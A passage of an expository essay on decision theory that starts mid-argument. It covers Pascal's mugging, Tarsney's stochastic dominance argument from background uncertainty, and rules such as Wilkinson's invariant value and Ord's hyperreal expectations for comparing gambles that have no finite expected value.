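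Z can be very close to a bell curve. For a bet with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, it can be a bell curve with a standard deviation of $3,500, plus random amounts that occur only 1.4 per cent of the time, which thicken the tails and bring the overall standard deviation to $3,525. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz note that risks such as unemployment or a change in house prices can be this large. They also construct a single Z, with a standard deviation of $3,000, that works for every pair of gambles whose results lie between −$10 and $10 and whose means differ by at least $1.

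Thin-tailed background noise cannot always make the option with the higher mean stochastically dominant. Suppose X has the higher mean but Y has the higher maximum. A sufficiently risk-loving person, whose utility from a payoff v is e^(tv) for some large t, will prefer Y. Adding independent noise to both options multiplies their expected utilities by the same number. If that number is finite, this person still prefers Y, so X cannot dominate. The noise must therefore have tails heavy enough to make the number infinite for some t.

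Whether Pascal may refuse the mugger depends on the background uncertainty he actually has. The theorem doesn't guarantee that he may, because it implies that for any two options with different means, some background would make the one with the higher mean dominate, and paying has the higher mean.

### How wide the background is

Tarsney gives three reasons to think that the tails are heavy enough. One is that thinner tails imply strange beliefs. Someone whose uncertainty follows a bell curve must think, far enough from the centre, that one total is vastly more likely than another that differs by a single life. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish such similar hypotheses.

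Cosmology gives another reason to expect heavy tails. The observable universe contains between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies, but it is only a small part of the whole universe, whose size has no known upper limit. Suppose the universe is finite and every curvature within a certain range is equally likely. A flatter universe is larger, so the probability that its volume exceeds V falls like V^(−2/3). If the number of galaxies is proportional to volume, its distribution has a tail index of 2/3 and therefore a heavier tail than the Cauchy distribution. If average welfare could be positive or negative, total value then has heavy tails on both sides.

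The third reason is that a mixture of distributions has a tail as heavy as the heaviest among them, so anyone who gives any credence to a heavy-tailed background has a heavy-tailed background overall. This also made it hard for Pascal to keep heavy tails out of his prior, where he did not want them.

These arguments about the tails are convincing, but what the rule requires also depends on how wide the background distribution is. Tarsney thinks its middle half should span at least a billion lives. On that assumption, a long shot cannot dominate saving one life for certain unless its chance of success is at least roughly 1 in a billion. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain the equivalent of 10⁵² lives, so a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing it is worth 10²² lives on average. The rule still permits an agent with this background uncertainty to save the one life instead.

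Pascal's wallet is a harder case because losing it is much less bad than losing a life. Suppose the middle half of a Laplace background spans a billion lives, or 2.5 × 10¹³ days at about 25,000 days per life. Paying then dominates only if Pascal's credence in the promise is above about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so he may refuse if it is 10⁻¹⁶. But if the middle half spanned more than about 550 billion lives, only about five times the number of humans who have ever lived, paying would dominate even at 10⁻¹⁶ and he would have to hand over the wallet. Someone who counts all welfare equally and thinks there may well be life in other galaxies could easily have a background this wide.

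Tarsney would accept this result because the case against choosing a dominated option is much stronger than our intuitions about long shots. If a bet that looks like a mugging turns out to dominate, that is a good reason to take it. But the rule against choosing dominated options may then require Pascal to pay Bostrom's mugger, which makes it a less reliable defence against muggings than it first appears.

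Uncertainty about the width strengthens the defence. A mixture takes its tails from its widest component, but a narrow component concentrates probability in a small range. Suppose Pascal gives a 1 in 1,000 credence to a Laplace background with a ρ of only 1,000 lives, or 25 million days. The total then has a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of falling within the most likely one-day range, however wide the rest of the mixture is. Losing the wallet would take the total below the bottom of that range far more often than the mugger could lift it above that point, so Pascal may refuse at 10⁻¹⁶. The mixture argument therefore makes long shots easier to decline, as well as making ordinary bets easier to justify in the tails.

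### Whether the background is independent

The background must also be independent of both the choice and its result. Pascal's choice doesn't seem able to affect distant galaxies, but its result might still be evidence about them. If a stranger really has magic powers, the universe is probably very different from the one Pascal thought he lived in, and the amount of value elsewhere may be different too.

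When the background is wide and the basic gamble's outcome depends on it, the gamble dominates only if its expected value is positive given each level of the background. Its chance of success must therefore stay above one third at every level. Someone might think that if the universe as a whole is terrible, most human lives are probably bad too. Saving two lives would then probably do harm in those cases, and the gamble would no longer dominate.

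Dependence between the background and an option's outcome can also make a long shot dominate. In an example from Kosonen, one option creates a happy life for certain and the other has a tiny chance p of creating n + 1 happy lives. A distant planet has no happy lives if the long shot succeeds. Otherwise it is equally likely to have any number from 1 to n, each with a probability slightly below p. The long shot then dominates the certain option. But n has to be about 1/p, so if p is 10⁻¹⁶, the planet's population must be uncertain over a range of about 10¹⁶ lives. That is about as wide as the earlier formula requires, even though this background was designed to make the long shot dominate.

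Another difficulty is that the universe may be infinite and contain infinite value whatever we do, in which case adding a few lives may not change the total. Tarsney replies that if every option has the same chance of each infinite outcome, dominance depends only on the finite outcomes. An agent who gives some credence to a finite universe can therefore set the infinite cases aside, which expected value theory cannot do. This does not help an agent who is certain the universe is infinite, unless there is some other way to compare infinite totals.

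### Why distant uncertainty should matter

It may seem absurd that a person's duties depend on how unsure they are about galaxies they can never reach. Bounded utility has a similar problem. Tarsney tries to make the dependence seem less strange with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah can choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years. If nothing else is at stake, either choice seems reasonable.

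Now suppose that a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10,000 years. The safe option of 100 years no longer guarantees Methuselah a happy century, so he can't choose it for that reason. His chance of at least 100 happy years is 50 per cent if he takes the safe option and about 50.16 per cent if he gambles. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total. Tarsney argues that someone who cares about total welfare is in the same position, except that the background years belong to other people.

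The story is persuasive as long as the box stays closed. But if Methuselah looks at the number inside before he chooses, neither option dominates, whatever the number is, so he may take the safe one. The rule therefore forbids the safe option while the box is closed, even though it would permit that option whatever number he found. This conflicts with the principle about discoveries that Wilkinson used in his argument about the Indus Valley.

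Methuselah can avoid the conflict by applying the rule to whole plans. Looking in the box and then taking the safe option, whatever the number is, is a dominated plan, because looking and then always gambling gives a better chance of reaching every level. But he then has to gamble even after he has seen the number, when the gamble is the only thing he is still uncertain about.

### Permission to refuse

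The dominance rule can make paying the mugger optional, but never irrational. *Exceeding Expectations* presents this as an advantage, because most people supposedly feel that nobody has to give up a substantial good for a minuscule chance of an enormous one, not that doing so would be wrong. Someone who thinks Pascal makes a mistake by handing over his wallet will want a stronger rule.

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with a rule that cannot rank two options unless one dominates, and recommends dominance only as a backup where expected values fail. Tarsney would reply that wide background uncertainty leaves few ordinary choices unranked. His results also apply to people who reject the new part of his rule. Bounded utility and risk-weighted utility both respect dominance, so people who follow them must also accept the basic gamble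 if their background uncertainty is wide enough, however cautious they are.

The permission can also lead to losses. The rule permits Pascal to exchange his 10 livres for the mugger's promise, since neither dominates the other, and then to exchange the promise for 9 livres for the same reason. He ends up one livre poorer. Applying the rule to whole plans instead of single exchanges prevents this, because a plan that ends with 9 livres is worse than keeping 10. But then what Pascal may do with the promise depends on what he gave up to get it.

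A comment under the forum post *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems* suggests that someone who is unsure which background distribution is correct could break the tie by treating dominance under at least one of them as a reason to prefer an option. By the theorem on independent noise, an option with a higher finite mean than its rival dominates it under some background, and the rival never dominates under any. An agent who considered every possible background and broke ties in this way would therefore always choose the option with the higher expected value, and so would pay Pascal's mugger.

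## Comparing options that have no expected value

Stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of options unranked. Several philosophers have instead tried to extend expected value to options whose mean is infinite or undefined. Their rules agree with ordinary expected value wherever it exists.

Wilkinson tests such rules on five choices. In each, the value of the distant future follows the Aquila game, whose tails have an index of 1/2 on both sides, or a skewed version of it. The easiest is the choice between two breakfast cereals, which leave the future exactly the same. Three others each change one thing:

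- Saving a life now adds a fixed value s to every outcome and changes nothing else.
- Campaigning for better political institutions makes a good future slightly more likely and a bad one slightly less likely.
- Reducing extinction risk makes it more likely that the game takes place at all. If it doesn't, the future has a value of 0.

The fifth and hardest choice makes several of these changes at once.

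### Adding up the differences

In 2008 Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two options directly instead of valuing each one separately. Suppose that in state i, which has probability pᵢ, one option has utility xᵢ and the other yᵢ. The relative expectation of the first over the second is

p₁(x₁ − y₁) + p₂(x₂ − y₂) + p₃(x₃ − y₃) + …

and the first option is at least as good if this total is not negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with the Altadena game, which always pays $1 more than the Pasadena game. Neither game has an expected value, but every difference is $1, so the Altadena game is better by $1.

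Matching by state fails when the options depend on different events. Lin, for example, had one St Petersburg ticket and could swap it for a separate one plus $100. The expected amount by which the new ticket beats the old is infinite, and so is the expected amount by which it falls short. Later versions by Colyvan and Alan Hájek, and by Christopher Meacham, match the options by quantile instead: worst result with worst, median with median, and so on. If A(P) is the level that option A has probability P of not exceeding, the relative expectation of A over B is

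∫₀¹ (A(P) − B(P)) dP

The two tickets now differ by $100 at every quantile, so the swap is worth exactly $100. Saving a life raises the value of the Aquila game by s at every quantile, so it is better than doing nothing. The campaign is also better, because it raises the value at every quantile.

The rule cannot compare the Aquila game with a sure outcome of 0. B(P) is then 0 throughout, so the formula reduces to the game's ordinary expected value, which is undefined. The rule also fails when two options give different chances of playing the game, so it cannot assess a reduction in extinction risk. Earlier writers accepted this limitation because such games are so peculiar. Wilkinson considers it disqualifying because people do make choices that affect whether humanity survives.

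### Averaging over many plays

Kenny Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) values a game by what happens when someone plays it repeatedly. A game has a weak expectation W if, for any margin ε, however small,

Pr(|average of n plays − W| < ε) → 1 as n → ∞

For the Pasadena game, W is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is also the total when the results are added in the order of the tosses. However long someone plays, the average will eventually move far from ln 2 again, but the chance that it is far from ln 2 after n plays shrinks towards zero as n grows.

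*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) states two conditions for a weak expectation. If we cap every gain and loss at a size t, the mean must approach a limit as t grows. The probability of a gain or loss larger than t must also shrink faster than 1/t. The Pasadena game only just meets the second condition. When t is the prize for n tosses, t times this probability is about 2/n, which slowly approaches zero. For the Cauchy distribution the product approaches 2/π, and for the Aquila game it grows like √t, so neither has a weak expectation. Averages of the Aquila game spread out as the number of plays increases. The rule therefore doesn't settle any of Wilkinson's five choices.

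A weak expectation, where one exists, may still be a bad guide to playing a game once. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that it can be a very bad one. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, also deny that the weak expectation is what a single game is worth to a rational agent, and recommend bounded utility instead.

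### Cutting off both tails

Easwaran later proposed a different rule, the principal value. It counts results between −n and n in full, counts anything beyond as 0, and lets n grow:

PV = lim (n → ∞) of the mean, counting only results from −n to n

The Aquila game has a principal value of 0 because its gains and losses cancel at every n. Adding s to every outcome raises the principal value to s, so saving a life is better than doing nothing.

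But a small change to a game can stop the rule from giving a value. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads, on toss n, then tosses again to decide whether they win or lose 2ⁿ utils. This game is symmetric and has a principal value of 0. Now add 1 util to every result. Leaving out results beyond ±2ⁿ keeps the loss of 2ⁿ − 1 but drops the matching gain of 2ⁿ + 1, which would add about 1/2 to the mean. As the cutoff moves outwards, the mean therefore keeps moving between about 1/2 and about 1, and it has no limit.

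Wilkinson's invariant value avoids this by cutting off equal probabilities instead of equal amounts. It removes a share ε from each end of the distribution and lets ε shrink to zero:

IV(A) = lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of A(P) dP

This method eventually counts every result, whereas trimming at a fixed threshold permanently ignores the most extreme ones. The invariant value is 1 for the symmetric coin game with the extra util and 0 for the Aquila game.

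A simplified version of the Aquila game shows what happens when good futures are more likely than bad ones. Suppose humanity survives with probability p. If it does, the future is good with probability g and otherwise bad, and its size exceeds x lives with probability 1/√x for every x of at least 1. For small ε, the trimmed mean is

(2g − 1) × (p²/ε − p)

If g is 1/2, this is always 0. If g is 0.6 and survival is certain, it is 0.2 × (1/ε − 1), which grows without limit as ε approaches 0. Invariant value is then infinite for every such option, so it cannot be used to compare them.

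Wilkinson therefore combines it with relative expectation. The relative invariant value of A over B is

IV*(A, B) = lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of (A(P) − B(P)) dP

If good futures are more likely than bad ones, increasing either g or p raises the trimmed mean at every small ε, so the rule favours both the campaign and the reduction in extinction risk. If bad futures are more likely, the rule ranks a higher chance of survival as worse.

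| Rule | Saving a life | Campaigning, skewed game | Reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative expectation | better by s | better | silent |
| Weak expectation | silent | silent | silent |
| Principal value | better by s | no distinction | equal if symmetric, no distinction if skewed |
| Invariant value | better by s | no distinction | equal if symmetric, no distinction if skewed |
| Relative invariant value | better by s | better | equal if symmetric, better if skewed towards good |

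Even relative invariant value is undefined in some cases. The alternating St Petersburg game pays (−2)ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n, so its possible payoffs are −2, 4, −8 and so on. As ε shrinks, the trimmed mean moves back and forth between −2/3 and −1/3, so it has no limit. Principal value is undefined too, because its totals alternate between −1 and 0. In *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value*, Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) combine weak and relative expectations in an approach that allows a comparison to yield a range instead of a single number.

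Goodsell gets a single number for this game without truncating it. He assumes that the ranking of two options stays the same if we shift or stretch all their outcomes in the same way, and reverses if we flip the sign of every outcome. The alternating game is a half chance of −2 and a half chance of the same game with every result doubled and its sign reversed. Suppose the game were better than a sure −1/2. Then the doubled and reversed copy would be worse than a sure 1, so the whole game would be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1. That even chance is worth −1/2, which contradicts the supposition that the game is better than −1/2. Supposing that the game is worse than −1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so it must be worth exactly −1/2.

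### Giving infinite expectations different sizes

Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* still gives each option its own value, but allows many different infinite values. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers and follow the usual rules of arithmetic. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord treats this sequence as one infinite number, ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then 2ω.

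Ord values a gamble by adding up its results, weighted by probability, in order of size. In the St Petersburg game, results up to size n contribute 1 util for each power of 2 up to n, so the game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down to a whole number, where ω is an infinite number. A 50% chance of playing it is worth half as much. By the same method, the Cauchy distribution has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2ω/π − 1.

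This also answers the coin-toss objection to Pascal's wager. If salvation is worth ω, a half chance of it is worth ω/2, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worse than wagering outright.

In this system, a heavier tail gives a larger infinite expected value. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1/2 has an expected value of √ω − 1, and one with an index of 0.4 has one of about two thirds of ω^0.6. The second value is infinitely many times larger, so even a one-in-a-googol chance of the second distribution is better than getting the first for certain.

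This conflicts with the continuity axiom. The gamble with index 1/2 ranks between nothing and the gamble with index 0.4, so the axiom requires some chance of the 0.4 gamble, and otherwise nothing, to be as good as the 1/2 gamble. No ordinary probability satisfies this, because any positive chance of the 0.4 gamble is infinitely better than the 1/2 gamble and a zero chance is worse. Ord suggests either dropping the axiom or allowing infinitely small probabilities, in which case a probability of about 1.5/ω^0.1 would make the two equally good. He thinks both responses are reasonable because some options seem infinitely better than others. But one of the main arguments for expected utility uses the axiom with ordinary probabilities, so an agent who accepts either response needs another justification for maximising expected utility.

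Some values also depend on a technical choice in constructing the hyperreals. In the alternating St Petersburg game, where the running totals alternate between −1 and 0, the value is −1 under one choice and 0 under another. Ord treats a claim as indeterminate if it is true under some choices and false under others.

Another difficulty is that the St Petersburg game is worth more than any of its possible results, which Russell and Isaacs illustrated with Lin's wasted journey. Ord's best guess is that we have to give up the principle that no gamble can be worth more than every one of its possible results.

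### The order of summation

Nover and Hájek argued that no order of adding up the Pasadena game's terms is privileged, and the same worry applies to these rules. Ord's value for the St Petersburg game is log₂ ω if he adds the results by size, but ω if he adds them toss by toss. Wilkinson considers a similar challenge to trimming equally from both ends. If we trimmed half as much from the top of the symmetric Aquila game as from the bottom, its value would be infinite instead of 0.

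Wilkinson replies that only equal trimming always gives a symmetric distribution the value at its centre. This is a good reason to reject lopsided trimming. It also counts against principal value, which gave no result for a coin game symmetric about 1. But many of the options that matter are not symmetric, and for these the two ways of cutting can give different results. The options below have the same distribution of sizes as before.

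| Option | Good future | Bad future | No future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 0% | 70% |

If we cut both options at the same size n, B is better, because the totals are about 0.2√n for A and 0.3√n for B. If we trim equal probabilities ε instead, A is better, because the totals are about 0.16/ε for A and 0.09/ε for B. In both cases the difference grows without limit, so each method makes a different option infinitely better, and symmetry does not settle which method is right.

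The two methods disagree because they treat probability and prize size differently. Suppose the tail index is 1/2. If prizes are cut off at a fixed size, halving the chance of a game halves its value, but doubling the prizes multiplies its value by only √2. If a fixed probability is trimmed from the tail instead, doubling the prizes doubles the game's value, but halving the chance reduces it to a quarter.

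Ord hopes that adding results by quantile could make a gamble's value proportional to both its prizes and their probability. Goodsell's discussion of doubled prizes implies that the St Petersburg game rules this out. The game is equivalent to a half chance of 2 utils and a half chance of the same game with all prizes doubled. If value were proportional in both ways, the chance of 2 utils would contribute 1 util and the chance of the doubled game would contribute the full value of the original game, so the game would be worth 1 util more than itself.

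### The failure of independence

Relative invariant value violates the independence axiom because half the chance of a game can be worth a quarter as much. It ranks A above B, but the ranking reverses when each option's chances are halved and the same 50 per cent chance of a bad future is added to both. The mixture containing A then has a 25 per cent chance of a good future and a 65 per cent chance of a bad one, so its trimmed total is about −0.36/ε. The mixture containing B has chances of 15 and 50 per cent, so its total is higher, at about −0.23/ε.

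Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, responds with an impossibility result. No theory can satisfy independence in full generality without violating at least one of several other conditions, which he thinks are together as plausible as independence. Violating independence may therefore be acceptable.

Goodsell keeps independence and proves that it is consistent with stochastic dominance, a complete ranking of options, and his principles about shifting, stretching and reversing outcomes. He must therefore reject at least one of Wilkinson's conditions. The failure of independence removes the usual argument that an agent should weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, but it does not refute invariant value, because each side has to give up something plausible.

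### The mugger's offer under these rules

None of these rules gives Pascal a reason to keep his wallet. If the mugger's offer is the only thing at stake, it has a finite expected value, and he gains 99 utils by paying under every rule. If he cares about everyone who will ever live, the Aquila game made his expected values undefined, so he could not use them to compare paying with refusing. But if the future is independent of the offer and the same whether or not he pays, paying is better by exactly 99 utils under both relative expectation and relative invariant value. These two rules restore the comparison in the same way that they rank saving a life above doing nothing.

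A skewed tail makes Pascal's position worse. Suppose humanity is certain to survive and a good future has a probability of 0.6. One project would save a billion lives for certain. Another would raise the probability of a good future by one in a trillion, which adds

2 × 10⁻¹² × (1/ε − 1)

lives to the trimmed mean. With ε fixed at Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, this is only about 4,000 lives, and saving the billion is better. But relative invariant value lets ε keep shrinking. Below about 2 × 10⁻²¹ the second project is ahead, and its lead then grows without limit. Saving any larger finite number of people would only delay the point at which it falls behind.

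Wilkinson concludes that if the tail is skewed towards good futures, even the slightest increase in its skew or probability is better than any finite gain in the present. He calls this surprising and counterintuitive. He notes that the other existing rules that can handle all his cases also imply it, and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value will too.

Goodsell's principles support that suspicion, because they lead to the same result without trimming anything. Under them, adding a billion lives in every case is as good as adding 10²¹ lives in only one case in a trillion. The second project turns a bad future into a good one in one case in a trillion. A good future has an infinite expected size, so it is better than a bad future with 10²¹ extra lives, and the second project is therefore better than adding a billion lives in every case. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion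 can't just object to the order of summation, but must reject one of the principles or deny that the future has such a tail.

The mugger now only has to persuade Pascal, without naming an enormous number, that handing over the wallet makes a good future slightly more likely. Pascal could reply, as Hiller and Hasan suggest, that keeping the wallet might do the same. But unless the two effects cancel exactly, the difference between them outweighs the value of the wallet, even if they differ by only one part in a googol.

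Uncertainty about the right model of the future doesn't reduce the problem. If Pascal gives a one-in-a-billion credence to a skewed model with a tail index of 0.4, a slight change in the odds within that model outweighs any change within a model whose index is 0.5. His choices then depend on the heaviest tail he gives any credence to. Wilkinson allows that the correct model might have a finite expected value, in which case Pascal wouldn't need Wilkinson's rule, or that all the plausible models together might produce a distribution too irregular for the rule to help.

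Ord accepts that his theory is reckless, and points out that Bostrom's mugging raises a similar problem with finite stakes. His best guess is that moral obligation has limits, so giving up a substantial good for a tiny chance of an enormous one might be better but not required. This may help someone whom a mugger asks to make a sacrifice for strangers. It does little for Bostrom's Pascal, who is bargaining for happy days of his own, so that paying seems to be in his own interest.
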